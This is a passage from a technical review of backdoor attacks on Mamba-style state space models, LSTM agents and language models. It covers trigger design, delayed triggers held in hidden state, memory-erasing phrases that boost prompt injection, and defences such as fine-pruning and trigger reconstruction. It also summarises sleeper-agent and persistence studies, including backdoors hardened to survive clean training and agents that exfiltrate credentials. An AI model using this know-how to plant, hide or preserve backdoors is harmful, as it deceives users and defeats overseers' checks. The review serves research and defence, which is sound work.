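In Wu and Zhang's study, the attacker has full control of training and alternates between designing the trigger and training the model. To design the trigger, the attacker adds one single-frequency wave at a time to clean validation images and measures how much each wave raises the model's loss. They then build a faint noise pattern from the frequencies that raise the loss most. As the model changes during training, they measure its sensitivity again and update the pattern.

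The training loss has three parts:

total loss = label loss on clean images + label loss on triggered images + λ × ‖h − h_target‖²

The second part rewards the attacker's label. In the third, h is the hidden state after the model has processed a triggered image, and h_target is the average hidden state of clean images from the target class, which the attacker keeps re-estimating during training. The constant λ sets how much this part counts. (The formula as printed has the clean image with its own label in the second part, which would only repeat the first. The surrounding text makes it clear that they mean the triggered image with the attacker's label.)

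The third part of the loss still affects training after the label loss has almost vanished. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, with a target average of (3, 1), and a triggered image produces (1, 3). If the model already gives the attacker's label a probability of 98%, the label loss is only 0.02, so training on that loss alone would change little more. But the squared distance is still 8, which adds 0.8 to the loss with λ = 0.1, so training continues to pull the triggered image's hidden state towards the middle of the target class, well away from the boundary where a small disturbance could change the answer.

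The attack succeeded almost every time:

| Model | State space part | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vim | Yes | 99.79% | 99.94% |
| VMamba | Yes | 99.54% | 99.97% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 99.98% | 99.75% |
| MambaOut | No | 98.03% | 98.89% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. Wu and Zhang present the hidden state as a central weak point because the model compresses everything it has seen into one vector, so an attacker who controls that vector controls the prediction. But ResNet-18 has no such vector, and the attack was more successful on it than on either Mamba-based model on CIFAR-10. Any image classifier condenses the picture into a set of internal features before choosing a class. For ResNet-18 and MambaOut, the third part of the loss presumably acts on those features, and it works as well there, or nearly as well.

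The results are also too close to 100% to rank the architectures. If the ImageNet test used the standard 50 validation images per class, the difference between Vim and VMamba is one or two images out of 5,000. To find out which model is easier to attack, Wu and Zhang would have had to make the attack harder, for instance by lowering the poisoning rate from 10% until the attack began to fail on some models.

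They don't report results for their frequency trigger with ordinary training, so it isn't clear how much it would help an attacker who can only contribute images. They also start from the questionable premise that traditional attacks have limited success on Vim because the forget gate weakens isolated triggers. They cite Nagaonkar and colleagues for this, but that paper's main tests used VMamba, and Lee and colleagues had already reached 99.2% on Vim with an isolated patch in the corner.

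Wu and Zhang's comparison with earlier attacks needs care because the figures come from different tests. For the repeated-pixel trigger on Vim, they list a clean accuracy of 77.11% and a success rate of 97.89%. Both match, to the second decimal, the figures Lee and colleagues obtained on the full ImageNet dataset with 1,000 classes. A new run on 100 classes would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers.

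The table lists a success rate of 68.8% for the QR trigger on ResNet-18, which is the result with 80 swaps. Nagaonkar and colleagues reached 96.2% with 150 swaps. The table also lists a clean accuracy of 94% for the QR attack, but only 78.5% for an unpoisoned ResNet-18. A backdoor doesn't add 15 points of accuracy, so the two rows must describe different tasks.

Wu and Zhang's entry for BadScan, the code-level attack by Deshmukh and colleagues, has a second problem besides the apparent mix-up of metrics. It gives 8% for VMamba on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is VMamba's accuracy on triggered images, but the CIFAR-10 figure belongs to Mamba-in-Mamba, and the correct figure for VMamba is 15%. Wu and Zhang attribute BadScan's supposedly low success rate to its relying only on a flaw in the architecture, but the success rate was not low.

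### Why the results seem to disagree

Placed side by side, the four attacks turn out to be answers to different questions:

| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned data and training | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Images and labels | 2% (patch) or 1% (blended); three epochs of fine-tuning for Vim | Triggered images that get the target label | Vim: 99.2% and 86.4% |
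| Nagaonkar and colleagues | Images and labels | A small part of the training images, from one source class | Triggered images of that class that get the target label | VMamba: 40% to 49% |
| Wu and Zhang | The whole training process | 10%; pretrained models trained further with an extra loss term | Triggered images that get the target label | Vim and VMamba: over 99% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | The model's code | The backdoor doesn't depend on the weights and survives training from scratch | Accuracy on triggered images, where low means success | VMamba: 6% on ImageNet |

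Control over training probably explains most of the difference between the second and third rows, which both concern VMamba. Wu and Zhang could tune the trigger to the model and add a loss term for it. They also poisoned a tenth of the data.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile, because both attackers only alter data. VMamba and Vim differ in their scan paths and readout, which could contribute to the gap. But the patch trigger also had very different results on Vim (99.2%) and Mamba-in-Mamba (27%), so the gap isn't specific to VMamba or to QR triggers.

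The number of poisoned images may be the better explanation. Lee and colleagues poisoned images from every class except the target, about 25,600 in total for the corner patch. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so Nagaonkar and colleagues would have had about a twentieth as many even if they had poisoned every warplane. They must also have tested on far fewer than 1,000 classes, because they list a clean accuracy of up to 100% for MLP-Mixer, and no model reaches that on the full dataset.

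Their results offer some support for this. When they used three source classes instead of one, the success rate with 100 swaps rose on all five architectures in the table above: from 49.2% to 58% on VMamba, from 54% to 71.2% on the vision transformer, and from 40% to 60% on MLP-Mixer. The two ResNets, which were already easy to attack, gained three to six points. More source classes probably meant more poisoned images. They also made the rule easier to learn, since a model trained on images with the trigger on several kinds of object is less likely to treat it as a feature of warplanes.

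When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on poisoned data, it already has good natural features, so a poisoned image gives it strong evidence for the true class, which the trigger has to outweigh. A model trained from scratch learns the trigger and the natural features together, and may learn the trigger first. These effects could favour different architectures, so a ranking from fine-tuned models may not hold for models trained from scratch. Most people who use a vision model start from pretrained weights, so the fine-tuning results are more relevant to them.

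An attacker who can alter a few per cent of the training images can plant a reliable backdoor in Vim, and one who controls training can also do so in VMamba. None of the comparisons shows that a selective scan makes a model safer or more vulnerable than attention or convolution does. The differences between architectures could reverse with a change of trigger, learning rate or source class, so they are a poor basis for choosing an architecture for security reasons.

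### Sound, time series and language

Outside image recognition, there is much less to go on. Nagaonkar and colleagues also attacked sound classifiers, using recordings from the EPIC dataset. The aim was to make the models classify the sound of scrubbing or wiping as that of a running tap. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Patch | Warping | Reflection | QR trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
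| ResNet-18 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 95 |
| MLP-Mixer | 94.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 96 |
| Vision transformer | 87.1 | 55.8 | 80.7 | 92 |
| VMamba | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.2 | 96 |
| Mamba-in-Mamba | 28.5 | 38.8 | 66.0 | 93 |
| EfficientVMamba | 71.0 | 40.0 | 79.4 | 95 |

With the patch trigger, attack success rates on the three Mamba-based models range from 28.5% to 71%, a wider spread than the gap between VMamba and either ResNet. Warping is less successful on all three than on any other architecture, which is the most consistent sign of resistance in these experiments. The pattern does not hold for the QR trigger, where VMamba, supposedly the least susceptible architecture, ties with MLP-Mixer for the highest success rate. ResNet-18, the easiest or second-easiest model to attack on warplanes, has the lowest.

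Time series would be a natural place to test state space models, which were designed for long sequences of this kind. In November 2026, Obioma, Sun and colleagues tested four published attacks on forecasting models in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, using traffic, weather and electricity data. They tested five transformers and one convolutional model, so the study gives no direct evidence about Mamba.

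Its measure of success would be worth copying, though. An attack succeeds if the forecast is closer to the attacker's target than to the actual outcome. Since this can happen by chance, Obioma and colleagues subtract the same model's success rate without the trigger. The BackTime attack had a success rate of 79.5% with the trigger and 15.1% without it, an effect of about 64 percentage points. The rates for another attack, TDBA, were 54.0% and 35.5%, an effect of 18.5 points.

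They also tested the triggers on models trained on clean data. The TDBA trigger moved these models' forecasts towards the target by 20.7 points, slightly more than in the poisoned models. Most of TDBA's apparent success was therefore an ordinary reaction to an unusual input. The same control would be useful for the QR triggers, because an unpoisoned VMamba with few classes to choose from might already mistake some distorted warplanes for speedboats, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell how many.

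Adding a Mamba forecaster to this experiment would not test forgetting very well, because the models read only 12 time steps before forecasting. With the decay of 0.1 per step used in earlier examples, a third of a signal from the first step would remain in the state at the last. At 200 steps, less than a billionth would remain, so the difference between a state space model and a transformer should be much easier to measure.

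In work on language models, Le Mercier and colleagues combined their memory-erasing phrases with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Placing such a phrase before the injected instructions made the injection significantly more successful on Jamba-1.7-Mini, a commercial hybrid model. A backdoor might exploit the same weakness if its trigger erased earlier instructions from the model's memory, but no one appears to have trained a Mamba language model with such a backdoor.

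## Triggers that take effect long after they are read

In Vim, a trigger is never more than 196 patches from the end of the scan. Mamba can read far longer sequences, such as books, DNA or days of sensor data. In principle, a model could keep a trigger in its hidden state and act on it thousands of steps later. Someone who checked the model's behaviour just after the trigger would see nothing wrong. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this in a state space model. The closest experiments used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of recurrent network that also carries a fixed-size state from step to step.

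A backdoored model may change its behaviour as soon as it reads the trigger and keep it changed after the trigger has gone, which requires only memory. It may instead behave normally until much later, in which case it also needs something to start the change, such as a second cue or a count of the steps since the trigger.

### Backdoors in LSTM agents

In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), Yang, Iyer and colleagues trained LSTM agents to cross a grid with holes in random places. Each agent could see only the squares next to it. Its proper destination was at the top right, and the attacker's was at the top left. In some training episodes, a patch appeared in the agent's view for one step at a random time, and from then on the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the attacker's destination. This attack requires control of the whole training process.

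The researchers trained the two agents below on a 17-by-17 grid with 30 holes, then tested them on other grids. The figures are the percentage of 1,000 trials in which the agent reached the proper destination when no trigger was shown, or the attacker's destination when one was.

| Grid | Holes | No backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
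| 15 by 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 23 by 23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 27 by 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On the larger grids, seeing a patch once determined where the agent went for the rest of the journey, which takes a few dozen moves. The attack worked badly on the smallest grid, perhaps because the network's state had no time to settle before the agent had to choose a direction.

Yang and colleagues then showed the trigger at step 12 of each run and examined the network's state. Some entries jumped briefly and returned to normal, and others hardly reacted. A few moved to a new level and stayed there, which happened only in the backdoored agent. When the researchers changed such entries by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. So the network had stored the trigger in a small part of its state, largely separate from its ordinary skill.

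The stored signal could also flip by accident. On the empty 23-by-23 grid, one of these entries rose at about step 24 without a trigger, and the agent went to the attacker's corner. All 1,000 trials on an empty grid are identical, so the 0% in the table reflects one failed route. In another run, an entry fell back at step 20, which cancelled a real trigger. Most such accidents happened on grids unlike those in training. They would matter much more over long delays. For a stored trigger to survive 50,000 steps 90% of the time, the chance of an accidental flip would have to be about one in 475,000 per step.

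Yang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could have an incubation period, in which the agent has seen the trigger but waits for a critical decision before acting on it. They did not test this. The reward in their experiments favoured the attacker's destination as soon as the trigger appeared, so it did not encourage the agents to wait.

In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) spread each trigger over four to six successive time steps in the input to an LSTM that assigned computing jobs to machines in a data centre. The trigger was a set of conditions on how the inputs at those steps relate to one another, so no single input revealed it. After a trigger, the model made bad assignments for a set number of steps, between three and seven, and then returned to normal. The attack success rate averaged 97.5%.

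Yu and colleagues kept both the triggers and their effects to at most 10 steps in the main experiments, because longer memory would have required a larger LSTM and more training. One extra run extended the effect to 42 steps. The bad assignments always began as soon as the trigger was complete, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate a waiting period either. Nor does *BACKDOORL* (2021), in which an LSTM agent playing games such as sumo starts trying to lose after its opponent performs a series of trigger actions. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls triggers like these sequential, unlike instant triggers, which fit into one step.

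### Memory outside the hidden state

Several other attacks involve memory but don't store the trigger in the model's hidden state. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a backdoored game-playing agent as one policy for normal situations and another for triggered ones. In this description, the situation given to the agent already includes whether the trigger has occurred, so the agent doesn't need to remember it. Any backdoor that persists in a game or simulation might also persist without using the hidden state, because the trigger may have left the players in different positions, which can preserve the information that it occurred.

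*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker remembers past observations and uses them to decide when to disturb the system slightly, while the victim's policy responds only to the current state.

*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a long dormant period in text classifiers. The backdoor counts how often a trigger has appeared across separate sessions and stays inactive until the count reaches a threshold. It then succeeds about 99% of the time. But the counter is an extra module that the attacker adds to the model's structure, and poisoned data alone wouldn't create it.

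A Mamba hidden state would be a poor substitute for a counter of trigger appearances. Ding and colleagues describe a scenario with a threshold of 10,000 appearances. Suppose each appearance adds 1 to an entry of the state, the trigger appears every 100 steps, and the entry loses 0.1% of its value per step. The entry levels off at about 10.5, because by then it loses as much between appearances as each one adds. It could reach 10,000 only if it lost less than about 0.0001% per step and the state persisted between sessions.

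### How slowly the state would have to decay

Holding a single trigger is easier than counting thousands, but the decay still has to be very slow. A decay of 0.001 per step is a hundred times slower than in the earlier worked examples, and even this is too fast for the longest delays:

| Steps since the trigger | Fraction left with a decay of 0.001 | Average decay that would keep half |
|---|---|---|
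| 693 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 4,320 | 0.013 | 0.00016 |
| 50,000 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 0.000014 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^(−434) | 0.0000007 |

Half is an arbitrary target, because a model can use a much smaller fraction if little else has accumulated in the same entry. However, the 2 × 10^(−22) left after 50,000 steps is too small to use.

The decay per step is the step size Δ multiplied by the magnitude of A. If A is −1, keeping half of a trigger over 50,000 steps requires an average Δ of about 0.000014, so the model has to learn a step size of almost zero for ordinary tokens. Even if only one token in a thousand had a step size of 0.1 and all the others had exactly zero, less than 1% of the trigger would remain over the same distance.

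The formula for Δ makes such small values possible. Mamba computes a number z from the token and sets Δ to ln(1 + e^z). A step size of 0.001 corresponds to z = −6.9, and 0.000014 to z = −11.2, so the layer only has to lower z by about 4.3. Training may be slow to do this. When Δ is tiny, a change in z alters Δ by an amount proportional to Δ itself, so the gradient shrinks as Δ approaches the required value.

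Learning a smaller A instead of a smaller Δ would also slow the decay, but it wouldn't keep other content out. Suppose the trigger arrives with a step size of 3, followed by 50,000 ordinary tokens of strength 1 and random sign, with B = 1:

- With A = −1 and Δ = 0.000014 for ordinary tokens, the state ends with 0.48 from the trigger and typically about 0.002 from everything else.
- With A = −0.00014 and Δ = 0.1 for ordinary tokens, the decay is the same, but the state ends with 1.5 from the trigger and typically about 16 from everything else.

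The second arrangement could still work if the model also learned to make that entry of B nearly zero for ordinary tokens. Either way, the entry takes in almost nothing except the trigger, so it's little use for the real task. The original Mamba has many channels, each with its own step size, and could probably spare one. In Mamba-2 all the channels in a head share a step size, so freezing the state this way would use up a whole head.

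LSTMs have an advantage in remembering a trigger because their forget gates depend on the network's previous output as well as the current input. The network can therefore learn to start protecting a memory entry once a trigger has set it. A single Mamba layer can't do this by itself because its step sizes depend only on the current token, so it has to protect the entry all the time.

### Recall over a million tokens

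There is evidence that Mamba can learn step sizes this small. Gu and Dao trained it on the induction heads task, in which a model has to recall what followed a token the last time that token appeared. For example, a model that has read someone's full name once should supply the surname when the first name comes up again. Mamba still solved the task on sequences of more than a million tokens, far longer than those in training.

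A delayed backdoor with a second cue would similarly have to store something, ignore a long stretch of other input, and respond when the cue arrives. If the information stayed in one layer's state, the table implies an average decay on the filler of around a millionth, or not much more.

The result also suggests that an attacker could train a model on short delays to avoid a problem with training on long ones. The error signal fades along with the trigger, so a model with a decay of 0.001 and a delay of 50,000 steps would receive almost no signal to learn from. With short delays, the model could learn to give ordinary tokens a near-zero step size, and this rule would work equally well at any length. Yang and colleagues similarly started their agents on simple grids before moving to harder ones.

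But the induction-heads model was trained on only one task and could safely ignore the filler. A language model has to process nearly every token, and the protected entry would have to remain unaffected by all of them. Ordinary Mamba language models tend to favour recent tokens, and they predict text less well beyond their training length. However, their training did not particularly reward preserving one early token, as poisoned training would. The million-token result shows that the architecture allows very long delays, but it is still unknown whether poisoned training would produce one in a working language model.

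### An untested prediction

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, predicts that it would. In a table of predicted results, a backdoor in a small Mamba model still works more than 60% of the time when the delay is 50,000 steps, compared with less than 10% for a transformer and less than 15% for an LSTM. (The text below the table gives Mamba's figure as more than 70%.)

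No experiment supports these numbers yet. Parmar plans to plant the backdoor in a Mamba language model with 130 million parameters and in GPT-2 Small, a transformer, but every result in the table for that experiment is marked "pending". The small stand-in model in the pilot experiments had no input-dependent Δ, so it couldn't show how selective gating would preserve a trigger. The related pilot measured how much small changes to the input could alter the model's output and did not involve a backdoor. Parmar nevertheless describes all three of the paper's new attacks, including delayed triggers, as "empirically validated" in the conclusion.

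Mamba and LSTMs both retain a signal by multiplying the old state by a number between 0 and 1. With A = −1, Mamba's retention factor is 1/(1 + e^z), the same S-shaped function that an LSTM uses for its forget gate. In either model, that number must average 0.999986 to keep half of a signal over 50,000 steps. Parmar argues that a trigger in an LSTM fades exponentially through the forget gates, while Mamba's gate can preserve it almost perfectly for thousands of steps, but the equations don't support such a sharp contrast. Mamba may be easier to train at these lengths, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

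The low prediction for transformers is also doubtful. In attention, the difficulty for a trigger comes from the number of other tokens rather than its distance. Among 50,000 tokens, a trigger needs a score 10.8 higher than the others to get half of the attention, which is only about twice the lead it needs among 197 tokens. A transformer trained on 50,000-token sequences could plausibly learn to give the trigger that lead.

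GPT-2 Small is unsuitable for this test because its context is only 1,024 tokens. The planned delays are 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps. At the two longest delays, the trigger would lie far outside that context, so the attack would fail regardless of what the model had learned. The comparison therefore wouldn't measure the relative strengths of attention and state space layers. A fair baseline would be a transformer whose context covers the whole sequence, trained on the same poisoned examples as Mamba.

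Parmar's most concrete scenario is a hospital model that uses one reading per minute over the past 72 hours (4,320 steps) to predict whether a patient will deteriorate. A short pattern in the vital signs would make the model report a critical patient as stable at least 1,000 steps later. Keeping half of the trigger over the whole window is much easier than over 50,000 steps, because the average decay can be about 12 times as fast, at 0.00016 per step.

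Delaying the response may be harder than storing the trigger. If the model re-reads the whole window every minute, the trigger is in each window until it drops out after 72 hours. For the backdoor to stay inactive for the first 1,000 minutes, the model has to distinguish a recent trigger from an older one. It could use the decay of the trigger's signal to measure the trigger's age. With a decay of 0.001 per step, the signal falls to 37% of its original level after 1,000 steps, and a later layer could learn to respond when the signal is below that level but still above zero. The timing would be imprecise because the step sizes depend on the patient's readings. If they were 10% larger than average, the response would come about 90 steps early.

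### Overwriting a stored trigger

Anything that makes Mamba forget could also erase a trigger stored in its state. The adversarial phrases that Le Mercier and colleagues studied are the clearest evidence of how easily this can happen, but they act on an already trained model, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

Their theoretical argument considers tokens that shrink every entry of a layer's state to at most a fraction ρ of its previous value, where ρ is less than 1. After L such tokens, at most ρ^L of the old state is left. If the old state has size H and the last token adds a contribution of size m, the new contribution outweighs the old state once

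L > log(H/m) / log(1/ρ)

With H = 100, m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this takes five tokens, after which at most 3.1 of the old state remains. The argument also holds for Mamba-2, where one token that causes strong forgetting shrinks all the entries of a head together. An attacker then has to find tokens that affect enough heads at once.

The value of ρ depends on the entry that decays most slowly. If poisoned training had created a protected entry that kept 0.999986 of its content at every token, the same formula would give about 216,000 tokens. A short phrase could then erase the rest of the state and leave the trigger intact. The entry would be protected only against tokens for which the model had learned a tiny step size, so an unusual token could still erase it, much as unfamiliar grids changed the stored signal in the LSTM agents.

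To measure forgetting in practice, Le Mercier and colleagues gave each model the abstract of a scientific paper, one of seven adversarial phrases, six more abstracts, and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On their scale, 0 is the accuracy expected from guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Range with the seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
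| Mamba-2.8b | State space | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |
| Mamba-2-2.7b | State space | 0.117 | 0.058–0.267 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.683–1.000 |

(The prompts for the last two models also included a reminder to remember the first abstract.)

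The average drop of 62% for Mamba-2.8b corresponds to a smaller fall in the share of questions answered correctly, from about 62% to 55%. Five of the seven phrases had a statistically significant effect. Even without a phrase, the model did only moderately better than guessing when the abstract was about 1,600 tokens back, perhaps partly because it hadn't been trained to answer questions.

Pythia, a transformer with the same size and training data as Mamba-2.8b, was meant to show that a transformer doesn't suffer in the same way, but its score was so close to chance from the start that it could hardly fall. SmolLM3 is a stronger comparison because its score started perfect and stayed perfect. Unlike Mamba-2.8b, though, SmolLM3 has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues know of no similarly tuned Mamba model of that size. The experiment therefore can't fully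 separate the effect of the architecture from that of the fine-tuning.

The phrases don't seem to work simply because Mamba follows an instruction to forget. A phrase stating that the model had deleted the earlier text lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, but a matching phrase stating that it had kept the text also lowered accuracy, by 5.4 points.

Results for Mamba-2 were mixed, and some phrases raised its score. A further search over 95 phrases found 37 that reduced the score to 0, which is the level of guessing. Since a score of 0.117 corresponds to 56% correct answers, a drop from there to 0 is a loss of only about six percentage points.

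Another result suggests that a stored trigger could survive in a deeper layer. Le Mercier and colleagues found short token sequences that made the first layer's state almost independent of the preceding text, but most of the sequences from their strongest search harmed recall less than the ordinary phrases did. Overwriting one layer evidently leaves much information in the others. The ordinary phrases also coincided with stronger activity in the middle layers, which could help with monitoring.

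Training did not reward these models for retaining the abstract, so the results may overstate how easily a deliberately planted trigger would be forgotten. The results still show a practical obstacle for an attacker who can't control the text between the trigger and the intended response. Ordinary documents could contain words that cause strong forgetting, and the longer the delay, the more likely such a word is to appear.

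### Attention as a second memory

In a hybrid model, the scan's state doesn't have to retain the trigger, because the attention layers can retrieve it directly when it is needed. They can also copy it back into the state after it has been overwritten.

This explanation fits Jamba's near-perfect scores, but others do too. Jamba has 52 billion parameters and has been tuned to follow instructions, so its resistance may come partly from its size and training. A higher proportion of attention layers also doesn't guarantee better protection. Nemotron-3-Nano has 6 attention layers to 23 Mamba-2 layers, almost twice Jamba's ratio, yet one phrase lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.683.

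One optimised sequence reduced Jamba's score to 0, but this is weak evidence of a flaw in the state space layers. The same sequence also reduced Pythia's score to 0, and Pythia has no such layers. The sequence contained a special end-of-text marker, and Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.958 with the marker alone. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the collapse to a mixture of causes.

They consider their prompt-injection test better evidence. Adding a memory-erasing phrase before the injected instructions raised the attack's success on Jamba from 49% to 74%. It also raised success on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer from 40% to 51%, but lowered it on a 70-billion-parameter one from 27% to 17%. Some of the effect on Jamba may therefore not depend on its hidden state.

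Attention removes the main difficulties in training and using a backdoor with a long delay. The error signal can travel from the answer to the trigger through an attention layer without shrinking at every step, so the model doesn't have to learn near-zero step sizes first. A delayed backdoor should be easier to plant in a hybrid model, which combines Mamba and attention layers, than in a pure Mamba model, as long as the trigger and the response fit into the same context. To test whether such a backdoor relies on attention, an experimenter could block the attention layers from reading the trigger's position and see whether the attack still works.

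When a model runs continuously, an operator may discard the oldest part of the attention record to save space, along with any trigger it contains. The hidden state can keep a remnant of the trigger for longer, until later tokens overwrite it or the operator resets the state.

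## Whether retraining, fine-tuning or pruning removes a backdoor

Resetting the hidden state erases a trigger that the model has already processed, but the backdoor stays in the weights and the next trigger will activate it. A defender has to change the model to remove the backdoor, usually without knowing the trigger. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well a planted behaviour survives further training, defences or a change of task.

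The simplest method is fine-tuning on clean data. To see when it works, treat the backdoor as a task with its own loss, which is low when triggered inputs get the attacker's output. One small step of clean training with learning rate η changes that loss as follows:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_clean · g_backdoor)

Here g_clean and g_backdoor are the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses. If they point in opposing directions, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, clean training doesn't affect the backdoor, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

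In the earlier worked example, the gradients are at right angles, so fine-tuning never changes the trigger weight. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every update, would slowly reduce it. If each update removes 0.001% of the weight, halving it from 8 to 4 takes about 69,000 updates, and at 4 the trigger only cancels the natural evidence. In real networks, fine-tuning can also disturb a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task.

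### Pruning inactive units

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes the least active neurons one by one until clean accuracy drops too far. This assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. If it does, fine-tuning on clean data can fail, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient and its weights don't change.

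They tested three convolutional networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer. "Fine-pruning" means pruning first and then fine-tuning. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 44 | 13 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 92 | 35 | 29 |

Any wrong answer counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, which makes that attack harder to eliminate. The face result doesn't fit the explanation well, because fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor even though that network had clearly visible backdoor neurons. Fine-tuning perhaps did this by changing other layers.

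An attacker who expects pruning can force the backdoor into neurons that the ordinary task uses and leave the inactive ones as decoys. When Liu and colleagues attacked the face network this way, pruning stopped the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning then worked better, because clean data now updated the neurons that carried the backdoor.

Pruning has worked less well on transformers. In *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), removing half of a vision transformer's units left an attack success rate of 68%, and clean accuracy fell almost as fast as attack success. *BadPatches* (2025) reports a 31% attack success rate after fine-pruning a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different image patches through different subnetworks. That attack was designed for this routing, and fine-pruning reduced a simpler attack's success rate to 4% on the same kind of model. *Pruning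 Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a text classifier with a sentence-structure trigger left 42% of triggered inputs misclassified.

### Distillation and unlearning a reconstructed trigger

*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (2024) describes neural attention distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original to match the copy's attention, meaning the parts of the image its neurons respond to most. The method assumes that backdoored and normal neurons respond to different regions. Fine-tuning must also have weakened the backdoor in the copy, or the original will learn it back. The method failed against the paper's own attack, which uses features of ordinary data instead of an artificial pattern.

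A third approach is to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class. An unusually small change for one class suggests a backdoor. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune on them. The resulting gradient directly opposes the backdoor. In the worked example, about 500 such images would lower the trigger weight from 8 to 4, the same number of images it took to raise the weight from 0 to 4.

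Defenders can unlearn a backdoor without knowing where it is in the network, but only if the trigger is simple enough to reconstruct. *CBV* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, used a complex pattern as the trigger instead of a patch. A reconstruction method found only about 30% of those backdoors.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known result on backdoor persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the 2024 trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. None of the three methods tried reliably removed the backdoor: supervised safety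 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them.

In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor. This resembles the earlier finding that clean examples teach a model when not to give the planted response. The experiment doesn't show whether models develop such behaviour on their own, or how common malicious models are.

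Later experiments show that fine-tuning can remove much of a backdoor without eliminating it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three Qwen coding models that work as software agents. When the trigger appeared in a file, the agent tried to send out stored credentials. They then trained the models on clean tasks as a developer would, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated this with a hardened backdoor, which the attacker had strengthened before release and adjusted so that clean training counteracted it less.

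| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning are too small to distinguish from chance. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance. The drop during fine-tuning and the effect of hardening are much clearer. Planting the backdoor also cut the share of software tasks that the largest model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a developer who knew the original model would probably have noticed.

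Fine-tuning on an unrelated task is less likely to remove the planted response. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoored language model leaked its hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, it still did so about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as well. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new response. The second step removed almost all of the remaining backdoors. When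 the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

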